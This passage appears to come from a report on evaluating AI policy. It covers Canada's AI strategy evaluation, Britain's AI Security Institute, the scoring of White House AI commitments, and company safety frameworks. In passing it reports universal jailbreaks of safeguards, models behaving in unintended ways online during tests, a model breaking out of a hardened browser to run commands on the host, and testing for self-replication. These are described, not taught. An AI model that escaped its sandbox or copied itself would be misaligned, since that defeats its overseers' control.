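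| Mila | 67% | 24 of 68 (35%) | 48 of 68 (71%) |
| Vector | 79% | 23 of 34 (68%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |

The shares in the last column are too high if any company gave both answers. They are shares of all the companies that returned a survey, although about 19 seem to have skipped this question. Even if all 19 were Amii partners, Amii's share would rise only to about 92%.

Most of the conflict therefore disappears for Mila and Vector, but Amii's 100% still looks too high. The institute may have asked only companies that had finished a project that year, whereas the ministry surveyed all 334 partners and a fifth responded. The 100% has an asterisk on the ministry's web page, but no note explains it. Amii's other 100%, for partners being better equipped to use AI, is easier to believe because none of its partners in the survey reported "no noticeable impact", while ten of Mila's did.

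The AI minister's briefing book, *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025), gives more flattering figures than the evaluation. It states that 75% of the more than 1,800 companies the institutes had trained or supported reported productivity gains, cost savings or other efficiencies, and it credits CIFAR and the institutes for the number. In the evaluation's surveys, 58% of partners reported moderate or significant productivity gains.

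### What recipients said would have happened without the money

The evaluators had no comparison group, so they asked funding recipients what would have happened without the money. Among the chairs who replied, 42%, or about 30 people, said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's support. About half said it would have been smaller, worse or later. Among leaders of cluster projects, 38% said their projects would not have gone ahead. Of the chairs, 61% had considered a research job abroad.

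These answers probably overstate the effect of the funding, even if everyone was sincere. Chairs serve five-year terms and have good reason to want the program renewed. A professor who could not have done one project might have done another of equal value, particularly with other grants. In the 2022 evaluation, 43 of the 51 chairs who answered a question about other grants also had money from the federal research councils. Chairs who considered a job abroad might not have received an offer or accepted one.

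The branch had warned of this weakness in 2022, when it noted that many interviewees delivered the program or benefited from it, so their responses "may have been positively biased". The new evaluation relies on the same sort of people but omits the warning. It lists only two limitations: some projects were at an early stage, and other federal AI programs made it hard to isolate the effect of this one. To address the second, the evaluators discussed the strategy's specific impact in more detail with stakeholders, who were the same kind of source.

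Recipients' evidence is more convincing when it goes against their interests. The clusters' project reports forecast 562 new jobs by 2025–26, but the project leaders' survey answers implied only about 162 so far. The evaluators gave both numbers and suggested that delays were the likely reason for the gap.

Better comparisons were possible. The institutes had more requests from small companies than they could meet, so they could have allocated some of the places by lottery and followed up the companies that missed out. For the chairs, whom the institutes nominate and CIFAR approves, the evaluators could have compared successful candidates with any who narrowly failed, or with similar professors elsewhere in Canada. They could have counted how many in each group left the country, without asking anyone to imagine what they would have done.

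### What a goal-free evaluator would have examined

A goal-free evaluator would start with what the strategy does, which is to pay professors, train students and help companies use AI, and then look for all its effects.

The evaluators counted the students who graduated, but a goal-free evaluator would also ask where they work now and what they are building. Someone who trains in Toronto and then joins an American AI company is a success by the strategy's count of graduates, a loss to the Canadian economy, and either good or bad for safety depending on the job. Ten of the chairs on CIFAR's 2023 list also worked at Google DeepMind, and two at Meta. These joint posts may bring Canadian universities money and ideas, or they may mean that the public is subsidizing some of the world's richest companies. The evaluators asked the chairs about collaborating with business but did not look into the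 joint posts.

The strategy's effects on safety could be good or bad. Interviewees said that long, flexible funding let chairs switch quickly to new topics such as AI safety. CIFAR's examples of its chairs' work include Foutse Khomh's research on keeping AI systems from causing harm and Sheila McIlraith's help in building ethics into computer science teaching at the University of Toronto. But in the same publication, CIFAR praises Adam Oberman for making the training of some AI models ten times faster, and Jeff Clune for work toward AI that might go on learning and inventing on its own. A goal-free evaluator worried about advanced AI would ask whether such work makes dangerous systems arrive sooner, and whether the safety research makes up for it. Nobody could answer that precisely, but an evaluator could at least count the chairs working on each kind of problem and check which of their methods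 other developers have adopted.

ISED's evaluators claimed that the strategy had advanced AI "ethics, and safety". They based this claim on the opinions of interviewees and survey respondents. The program data and client surveys they cite as confirmation concern patents, products, efficiency and jobs.

Business adoption of AI also has side effects. More than a third of the institutes' partners said AI had reduced manual work or automated more of their processes, and the evaluators recorded this as a gain in productivity. They counted the jobs the program created but not any it removed, and they did not ask whether the new AI systems had made harmful mistakes. The companies' workers and customers could answer these questions better than their managers could.

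The goal-based evaluation did find one thing that the goals left out. CIFAR staff and others told the evaluators that international work on responsible AI had become essential, but that the second phase had not planned or funded it, so CIFAR and its partners were covering the cost themselves. One of the three recommendations was to find specific support for this work. Open-ended interviews can reveal such gaps whichever method the evaluators follow, although interviewees who want more funding are more likely to mention them.

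### A ministry evaluating itself

The head of evaluation at ISED reports to the deputy minister, the ministry's most senior civil servant, who also gives final approval to evaluations. The evaluators therefore had good access to the program but little independence over funding or publication, and they drew their questions from the program's own logic model. But the ministry could not skip the evaluation, because Canadian law requires one at least every five years for spending programs of this size. Outsiders also review the evaluation branch itself every five years. The evaluators were frank about the late computing project, but they recommended only better coordination and help with CIFAR's international work. None of their recommendations addresses the easy targets or the falling share of elite researchers.

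The date on the evaluation is almost certainly wrong. It is dated January 2025 on the cover, but it examines the period up to 31 March 2025 and includes figures for that full financial year. The ministry's evaluation plan still listed it as work in progress in June 2025, and it appears under 2025–26 in ISED's list of evaluations. January 2026 would fit, in which case the year on the cover is probably a typo.

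That list includes no official response to the recommendations. This is weak evidence that the ministry never wrote one, because the list also omits the ministry's response to the 2022 evaluation.

No outside body seems to have evaluated the second phase in comparable detail. The Dais, a Canadian policy institute, argued more broadly in its *Submission to the Consultation on Canada’s Renewed AI Strategy* that Canada's lead in AI research had not produced widespread innovation or productivity gains, that few companies outside the largest had adopted AI, and that public trust was low. The ministry's evaluators largely agree about adoption, but they did not examine public trust.

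The government launched its next strategy on 4 June 2026 (*Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All*, 2026). In his introduction to *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the minister credits more than 11,000 public submissions and a task force of 28 experts, but not the evaluation. Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, objected that this consultation's short deadlines favored people with time and resources. BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* complained that the ministry's summary of the responses contained hundreds of vague action items.

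The new strategy shares several of the evaluators' concerns. It aims to raise business adoption from 12%, a newer figure than the evaluators', to 60% by 2034, and it promises more computing power and closer work with other countries. The ministry could have taken these points from the evaluation, but it could just as easily have taken them from the consultation or the news. It probably did not want to repeat the evaluation's finding about talent. The strategy's list of Canada's advantages includes "one of the strongest concentrations of AI talent on the planet" and does not mention the fall from 10% to 3%.

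## How Britain's AI Security Institute accounts for its results

Britain's AI Security Institute works entirely on safety, which is only a small part of Canada's AI strategy. The institute tests the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models, often before companies release them, and advises the government on the risks. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. In a statement to Parliament that month, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), ministers described a remit centred on security, including closer work with defence scientists and the intelligence community, and a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

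The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to its annual report (DSIT, 2026), the department has set aside £240 million for the institute over the four years from April 2026, an average of £60 million a year, and the institute has more than 100 technical staff. It will probably get more money from the November 2026 Budget, which added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), which announced the £500 million, does not break the sum down.

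### A mission to reduce surprise

Official statements of the AI Security Institute's purpose differ. According to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), a notice for a £5 million research contract, the institute's mission is to "minimise the surprise to the UK and humanity" when AI suddenly improves. In a March 2026 answer, included in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister described the purpose as deepening understanding of frontier AI risks. On its website, the institute says it also aims "to affect how AI is developed".

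A goal-based evaluator would have to choose between the mission in the contract notice and the goal of changing how companies develop AI. An institute that predicted a disaster perfectly but did nothing to stop it would have achieved the first but not the second.

Surprise is also hard to measure. People rarely write down what they expect, and afterwards they tend to think they saw it coming. The mission doesn't specify whose surprise counts most, and ministers, engineers and the public expect different things. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office described frontier models as advancing "much faster than anyone expected". If that were literally true, the institute would have failed at its mission after three years, but the wording is a politician's. Without a record of what the institute expected, nobody can tell whether its staff were surprised too or had been giving warnings that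 others ignored.

One solution would be to collect forecasts before each test. Suppose the institute is about to give a new model 100 hacking tasks. A group of officials estimate how likely the model is to complete 0 to 25 of them, 26 to 50, 51 to 75, or 76 to 100. If an official gave probability p to the range that turns out to be right, the official's surprise is log₂(1/p) bits. If the model completes 80 tasks, an official who gave the top range a 5% chance scores 4.3 bits, and one who gave it 50% scores 1 bit. Someone with no idea, who gives each range 25%, always scores 2 bits, so officials who average more than 2 would have done better by giving every range 25%.

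To test whether it reduces surprise itself, the institute could brief a random half of the officials before they make their forecasts. If the briefed half averaged 1.5 bits of surprise and the others 2.5, the briefings would have removed one bit, roughly doubling the probability that officials gave to what actually happened.

This measure would cover only the questions people thought to ask, and the worst surprises may be about something else. The institute could also make itself look good by asking easy questions, so outsiders should set some of them. But the measure would take little work, and the institute already produces suitable results. It recently found that two leading open models, which anyone can download, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Officials could have written down their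 guess of the new gap before the tests and then learned how far off they were.

### Ten achievements

In a blog post, Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director at the time, listed ten achievements, several of which also appear in the ministry's annual report. Sorting the main ones shows how far each is from evidence that the institute made anyone safer:

| Reported success | Type | What would show an impact |
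|---|---|---|
| More than 30 models tested | Output | Safer models than companies would have released without the tests |
| First *Frontier AI Trends Report* | Output | Decisions that readers would otherwise have made differently |
| Weaknesses found in companies' safeguards | Output | Weaknesses that nobody else would have found in time |
| Weaknesses that it "helped fix" | Outcome | Fixes that companies would not have made anyway |
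| Testing tools that others now use | Outcome | Better or cheaper tests than users would have run with other tools |
| Research grants | Output | Useful research that no one else would have funded |
| Crisis exercises and briefings for officials | Output | A better response to a real emergency |

Beaumont also counted agreements with AI companies and improvements to the institute's own team. These are resources for the work, so they don't count as any of the three.

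The table lists no impacts, because Beaumont did not estimate what would have happened without the institute. That is normal for a year-end blog post, and some of the outputs are necessary steps, since nobody can fix a weakness before finding it. In one exercise with the security company Gray Swan, testers identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents, but a total like that depends heavily on whether they count variations of one trick separately.

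The ministry's annual report, a more formal account, also relies on outputs and lists the publication of the trends report as a key achievement. The institute's work falls under an outcome called "technology you can trust", whose only indicator is the percentage of adults who say they have recently come across potentially harmful content or behaviour online. That was 63% in 2022 and 66% in 2025. The institute could do very well or very badly without changing this figure. Canada's ministry set targets that were related to its AI strategy, though some were very easy to meet.

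### Weaknesses in companies' safeguards

The institute makes people safer most directly when it finds a flaw that a company then fixes before release. Beaumont wrote that tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. Some were new universal jailbreaks, which are single methods of getting a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. He did not say how many vulnerabilities were fixed, or how many of those fixes came before release.

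Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute "highly effective" and mention dozens of vulnerabilities found in tests before release. Their source for the vulnerabilities is the ministry's annual report, so they are repeating the government's claim, not providing independent evidence for it.

AI companies' own testers, and the outside testers they hire, would presumably have found some of the flaws the institute reported. The institute may have an advantage in areas such as biological weapons, because it can draw on national security experts. A company's records could settle much of this by showing which flaws its staff already knew about when the institute reported them, and when the company fixed each one. But a fix does little good if attackers can easily find another way in.

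### Influence on the government

The best evidence that the institute has changed decisions comes from the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. In a letter dated 29 November 2026, the institute's directors warned him that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they called this belief highly uncertain (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). He quoted the warning to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

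Burnham's word is better evidence than the institute's own, although a prime minister also benefits from showing that experts agree with him. It is harder to tell what he would have done without the letter. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before it was dated. The previous week, an apparently AI-assisted cyberattack had forced the pensions ministry's services offline. Governments seldom draw up plans for an international agreement overnight, so the letter may have supported a decision he had mostly made already.

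The institute could still have shaped that decision earlier. Until the end of September, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) records. Because she held both jobs, the institute's findings are more likely to have reached the Prime Minister, but their influence is harder to separate from that of her own advice. An evaluator could compare policy drafts from before and after each briefing.

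In a parliamentary exchange in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister said that the institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their launch, and that the government had then advised companies and regulators on how to protect themselves. The National Cyber Security Centre helped write this advice. The centre might have given much the same advice without the tests, since the minister described many of the necessary precautions as basic, but the tests may have made the advice quicker or more specific.

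### Institutes abroad

A minister told the House of Lords in March 2026 that other countries had created similar institutes "in UK AISI's image" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten such countries, including France and Japan, and write that Britain often helped. The British example probably affected when these institutes appeared and what they looked like. But many governments were worried about AI by 2023, and some would have set up a technical office anyway. The founders of the foreign institutes could explain Britain's influence better than British ministers can.

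Institutes modeled on Britain's can also change; the American one, for example, is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, without "safety" in its name. The number of institutes doesn't show whether they have made AI safer, because that depends on what each one does.

Inspect, the institute's free software framework for running tests, may be a clearer case of influence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. This saves them from building their own, but an error in the shared tool could mislead all of them at once.

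### Could testing make companies look too safe?

Eastern Eye reports that models behaved in unintended ways online during the institute's tests, without causing real-world harm, and that the institute then halted some tests, tightened its controls and reported the matter to two British authorities.

A less visible side effect could be undeserved credibility for AI companies. A company that gives its model to a government institute can mention this in its announcement, and customers may assume that the government has approved the model. But the institute does not license models, and a company can release one whatever the tests find. Official language may add to the confusion by making evaluation sound more like a service than an inspection. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office offered the institute's expertise to AI companies "to support them with independent evaluation".

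The institute's defenders could reply that it has been blunt in public. In its November letter, the institute says current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that it finds no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. Companies would not use these statements in advertisements. Without the institute, companies would still advertise their own tests, which deserve less trust. Researchers could measure how mentioning government testing affects credibility by showing people the same product announcement with and without a line about the testing, then asking how safe they think the model is.

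### Access that companies can refuse

The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had reviewed them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. Anthropic launched another model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, then reported that the company had declined to submit a model for testing for the second time within a month. The White House later reversed its position, according to a *Telegraph* report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

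Companies give the institute access to their models voluntarily, which limits what it can claim. The total of more than 30 models tested doesn't show how many important ones it missed. Its directors also have a reason to be gentle with a company whose next model they hope to test, and outsiders would find it hard to tell if they were. One parliamentarian has asked for a law that would let the institute delay or prevent a dangerous launch.

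The September interruption, however, began with a request from the American government, so it is not evidence that companies punish the institute for bad results. A British law might not have helped much against the White House. Companies that cooperate willingly may also share more than the law could force them to, and the institute doesn't need anyone's permission to test open models.

The interruption also gives evaluators a useful comparison. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (12 October 2026) announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. If the institute finds serious flaws in a model that it could not test before release, then the company, and any American officials who reviewed the model, missed those flaws or left them in place. The flaws would give a rough idea of what the institute's earlier tests had been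 preventing. The comparison would cover only a few models, but it wouldn't depend on anybody's opinion of the institute.

### Has anyone independent evaluated it?

A search in early December 2026 found no independent evaluation of the institute, published or planned. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, would be an obvious body to carry one out. Its *Science and innovation* page lists an audit of the ministry's 2025–26 accounts, but a financial audit checks how a ministry reports its money, not whether each program worked. The office's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25* (2025) notes that work was still under way to define the ministry's priority outcomes and how to measure them. It also shows that one senior official was responsible for both the institute and "AI opportunities", so the same person had to promote AI and oversee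 the body that warns about it.

Parliamentary committees have shown some interest in the institute. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, not to evaluate the institute. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned the ministry's leaders in July. The summary of its follow-up letter, *Correspondence from Chair to Secretary of State for Science and Technology* (2026), covers subjects including drug pricing and phone theft, but not the institute.

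The ministry's own rules favor evaluating the institute. Its evaluation strategy (DSIT, 2025) expects evaluation to take about 1 to 10% of a program's budget, which would be £2.4 million to £24 million of the institute's £240 million. Programs worth over £40 million that need approval from the ministry's investment committee must have a steering group to bring in outside challenge, and the ministry has promised to list all its evaluations on a public registry. It also warns that counterfactuals are hard to establish in science and technology, where samples are often small and benefits can take decades to appear. That is a good reason to start recording forecasts and fixes now, because they will be much harder to reconstruct later.

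## Scoring AI companies on their promises to the White House

Like Britain's AI Security Institute, the United States has relied on the goodwill of AI companies. In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven of them to make eight public promises about safety, but it set up no way to check whether the companies kept them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, later tried to check from the outside. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they gave the companies scores ranging from 13% to 83%. This is goal-based evaluation because the criteria come from the promises.

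### Eight promises in three rounds

The companies promised to:

1. attack their own models in search of dangerous flaws, which is called red-teaming, and have outside experts do the same;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect their model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
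5. help people recognize AI-generated sound and images, for instance with watermarks;
6. publish their models' abilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses;
7. study risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change, and help the public learn about it.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders had promised very little. The September text covered any model more powerful than each signer's own best model.

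The promises carried no penalties and were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the companies' promises. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all sixteen companies whether they would keep their promises, for its article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Inflection, Scale AI and Nvidia indicated they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, while OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements that did not answer the question. The article has no reply from the other seven.

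### How a promise became a score

Many of the promises are too vague to check. The companies committed to "protecting children", for example, without saying from what. Wang and colleagues therefore split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the text, and decided what evidence would count as a yes. The promise on model weights became three questions. The appendix to Wang and colleagues shows how OpenAI did on them:

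| Wording of the promise | What counted as a yes | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| "storing and working with the weights in an appropriately secure environment" | Security controls specifically for model weights | Yes, it described secure research environments |
| "establishing a robust insider threat detection program" | A program that covers the company's models or AI services | No evidence found |
| "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it" | Access limits on the weights, not just on data or code | Yes, it described an internal system for authorizing access |

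OpenAI scored 2 out of 3 for protecting its weights, 3 out of 3 for red-teaming, 4 out of 4 for sharing information, 2 out of 2 for rewarding outsiders, 4 out of 4 for marking AI content, 5 out of 7 for public reporting, 3 out of 4 for research on social risks, and 2 out of 3 for work on society's problems. Its total was 25 out of 30, or 83%.

Because every question is worth one point, public reporting counts for more than twice as much as protecting the model's weights. A company earns as much for publishing its model's test results, which it would do anyway to attract customers, as for monitoring its staff for theft. If the eight promises counted equally, OpenAI's score would rise to 85%, but the average for all sixteen companies would fall from 53% to 49%.

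The researchers accepted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, which excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They collected each company's main documents, used the AI search service Perplexity to look for more, and read the results themselves. Two of them then separately answered all 480 questions (30 for each company), supporting each answer with a quotation.

The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 75.6%. The paper calls this "substantial agreement", which is generous, because about half of the final answers were yes and the scorers would have agreed about half the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance, is roughly (0.756 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.51, which statisticians usually call moderate. The whole team settled the 117 disagreements by discussion. They attributed these mainly to the promises' vague wording, and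 they published their reasons for every score so that readers can dispute them.

### The results, and some free points

| Promise | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on social risks | 4 | 55% |
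| Society's problems and public education | 3 | 35% |

OpenAI scored highest, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

The 92% score for marking AI-generated content is inflated, because half of the companies had no flagship model that produced sound or images and the researchers gave them full marks by default. Palantir, which does not develop frontier models, caused a similar problem with model weights. The published paper gives two averages for that promise, 17% with Palantir counted as zero and 22.9% with Palantir given full marks. In all, the companies seem to have received about 36 of their 256 points by default. Leaving out the questions where this happened lowers the average score from 53% to just under 50%.

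The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies that build the most advanced AI, scored highest. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership alone earned two points, both for sharing information, but without those two questions the gap would still be about 30 percentage points. The members may have behaved better, but they are also mostly large companies that publish long technical reports on their models, which can give researchers more evidence for awarding points.

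### Should silence count as failure?

A company that kept a promise without telling anyone got a zero for it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that only the sixth promise required the companies to publish anything. They still think the rule is fair because the companies made their promises in public, say they favor transparency, and could reveal more without hurting their profits, reputation or security. Each company can also control its own score by choosing what to publish. This makes the rule even-handed, but it means that even evaluators who take no money from the companies depend on them for evidence.

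The rule is hardest to justify for model weights, because describing a company's defenses in detail would help thieves. The researchers reply that at least one company disclosed each of the three protections. Their reply is convincing for these questions, which cover only whether a protection exists, because a thief learns little from hearing that a company watches for insider theft.

The public learns little from it either. A company could raise its score from zero to 100% by publishing three sentences, without changing its security at all. The 17% means that the researchers found evidence of 8 out of a possible 48 protections. The other 40 may or may not exist, so even if everything the companies published was true, they could have had anywhere from 17% to 100% of the protections they promised.

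Inflection scored zero on protecting its model weights. About two weeks after the study's cutoff, it told the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, that it encrypted its weights and let only authorized staff with extra background checks handle them. Nobody outside the company checked this, so Inflection may have been keeping the promise without saying so or may have overstated what it did. Meta also scored zero, but it lets anyone download the weights of Llama 3.3, the model on which the researchers scored it. The promise covered only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so Meta had to protect these only until it released them.

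Companies could also get points they arguably didn't deserve. The researchers gave credit for good steps even when a company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse. OpenAI got both points for rewarding people who report flaws, based on a page it published in 2023. But in July 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's reward program excluded problems with the models themselves. OpenAI may have widened the program later that year, but a page from 2023 isn't evidence of that.

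A better scale would mark a broken promise differently from a lack of evidence. An auditor could inspect secrets such as security arrangements in confidence and publish only whether the company kept its promise.

### Did the pledges change what companies did?

A company that was already doing everything on the list in 2022 and kept doing it would have earned a full score. The researchers searched for actions since the start of 2023, more than six months before any company signed the commitments. They cited a page from 2019 when they awarded Salesforce its point for protecting children.

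The promises probably described, at least partly, what the companies were already doing. *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, pointed out that the companies would already be red-teaming their models and that several already published some information about them. Prem Trivedi of the Open Technology Institute told FedScoop that these were not "game-changing commitments".

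In December 2024, the Brennan Center asked the companies what they had done to keep their promises, and they replied in letters. The center's report, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), rates only a separate agreement on elections and accepts the companies' claims without checking them. But the center also published the letters, and six of them discuss the White House promises.

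Several of the letters describe both old and new work. Palantir cited a reward program for reporting flaws that it had started in 2019. Google said its efforts built on work it began in 2014. OpenAI listed a grant program that it had announced in May 2023, two months before it signed. Amazon (2025) wrote about testing and watermarking its Nova models but did not say whether it would have done so without the promises. The Brennan Center had asked only what each company had done "to align with" the promises, which companies could answer by listing their good work.

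Stability AI's letter has the clearest signs of change. The company signed in September 2023, hired its first chief information security officer in March 2024 and set up an internal red-teaming program that June. The promises may not have caused these changes. A young company whose image generators can produce abusive pictures needs such staff anyway, and it had also signed agreements on elections and child safety in early 2024. Stability AI scored only 37% in the study, less than half of OpenAI's score, though OpenAI may have changed less. It got no point for internal red-teaming because its published description did not separate internal tests from external ones.

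The Frontier Model Forum is the best candidate for an effect of the promises on the larger companies. The companies promised to "establish or join a forum" for safety standards, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded theirs in the same month they signed. OpenAI wrote that after signing, it started a group at the forum to work out how companies could confidentially warn one another about dangerous capabilities. But the founders may have already been planning the forum when they made the promise to the White House.

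Self-replication is a more revealing case because the promise was one of the few precise ones. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) calls for companies to give significant attention in their red-teaming to whether models can copy themselves. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for this. Meta replied that it tested whether models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which might be an early sign of the ability to self-replicate. By the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues could find only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list.

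The promises probably did make companies report more. Google published a progress update in 2023 and Salesforce published one in 2024, and neither would have done so without the promises. Anthropic has a web page that matches each of its promises to what it has done. But disclosure is also what the study scores, so a rise in the scores could come entirely from better reporting.

### A fairer test of the pledges

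The three rounds of signing would allow a better comparison. Researchers could take the same 30 questions, find out when each company first took the action covered by each question, and compare companies that had signed with those that had not. Apple did not sign until 2024, and xAI, Elon Musk's company, never publicly did. Suppose the first seven companies were keeping an average of 12 promises just before they signed and 17 a year later, while companies that hadn't signed went from 5 to 8. The signers gained 5 and the others 3, so the estimated effect of signing would be 2 extra promises kept.

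Even this could mislead, because companies that were about to improve anyway may have been more willing to sign, which would make the promises look too effective. The promises would look less effective than they were if companies that hadn't signed copied those that had. The researchers would also still need evidence from inside the companies, since without it they would only be comparing dates of publication.

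A goal-free evaluator would also look for effects that none of the 30 questions covers, such as unearned credit. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can create the illusion of action at a company that changes nothing. The Brennan Center complained that signers of the elections agreement could gain goodwill without having to account for what they did next.

The promises' largest side effect may have been on legislation. Some people told Transformer that voluntary promises were a good first step because they were quicker than legislation and let officials see how a policy might work. An Amazon executive called them a foundation for the industry's work with governments around the world, and in May 2024 many of the same companies promised safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul. But the promises may also have made binding rules seem less urgent. If they delayed a good law by a year,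 that could easily matter more than a few extra bug bounties and watermarks. An evaluator could look for the promises' wording in later bills and ask congressional staff whether anyone had used them as a reason to wait.

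## Company safety frameworks, where the company sets and changes the criteria

The White House promises were hard to check, but no company could edit them after signing. A company can, however, replace its safety framework, the published policy on which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. The company also writes the policy and decides whether it has followed it.

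The first frameworks date from 2023. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, the testing organization ARC Evals, now called METR, helped Anthropic write its Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September. OpenAI published its own framework in December. In May 2024, companies from across the industry agreed at an AI summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had kept this promise and six, including Mistral and Inflection, that had not. It also cites the Seoul commitments for the principle that a company should pause if it can't put adequate controls in place.

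### From threshold to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is typical. It covers a model's ability to help people make biological or chemical weapons, to hack, and to speed up AI research. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical for hacking if, for example, it needs no human help to develop zero-day exploits, minor and severe alike, against many well-defended critical systems in real use. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about.

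OpenAI first runs automated tests, having set in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. It can then add slower evidence, such as laboratory studies or work by human experts. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews the results and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, such as refusing dangerous requests and monitoring for misuse. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI is supposed to "halt further development" until it has specified them. The company's top leadership can reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

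OpenAI's highest threshold, Critical, came into use in the summer of 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its coming model Astra was Critical for hacking. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, both rated the model Critical and declared its safeguards good enough for release.

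### Writing, judging and rewriting a criterion

The criteria in safety frameworks are self-referential in every sense, because companies write, interpret and rewrite them.

OpenAI sets its own definition of severe harm. Under its voluntary Preparedness Framework, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy laws in California and Europe, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. A cyberattack that killed 500 people would count in the legal document but not in the voluntary one. OpenAI justifies the higher threshold by saying that the worst risks should get the most attention. That is defensible, but the threshold also affects which dangers the company tracks at all. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, partly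 because persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm.

In a February 2026 dispute, OpenAI judged whether it had met its own safety criterion. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. Before a model at that level is used on a large scale inside the company, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model acting against its developers' intentions. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that can also work alone for long periods. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* adds that OpenAI admitted it had no robust way to assess that ability.

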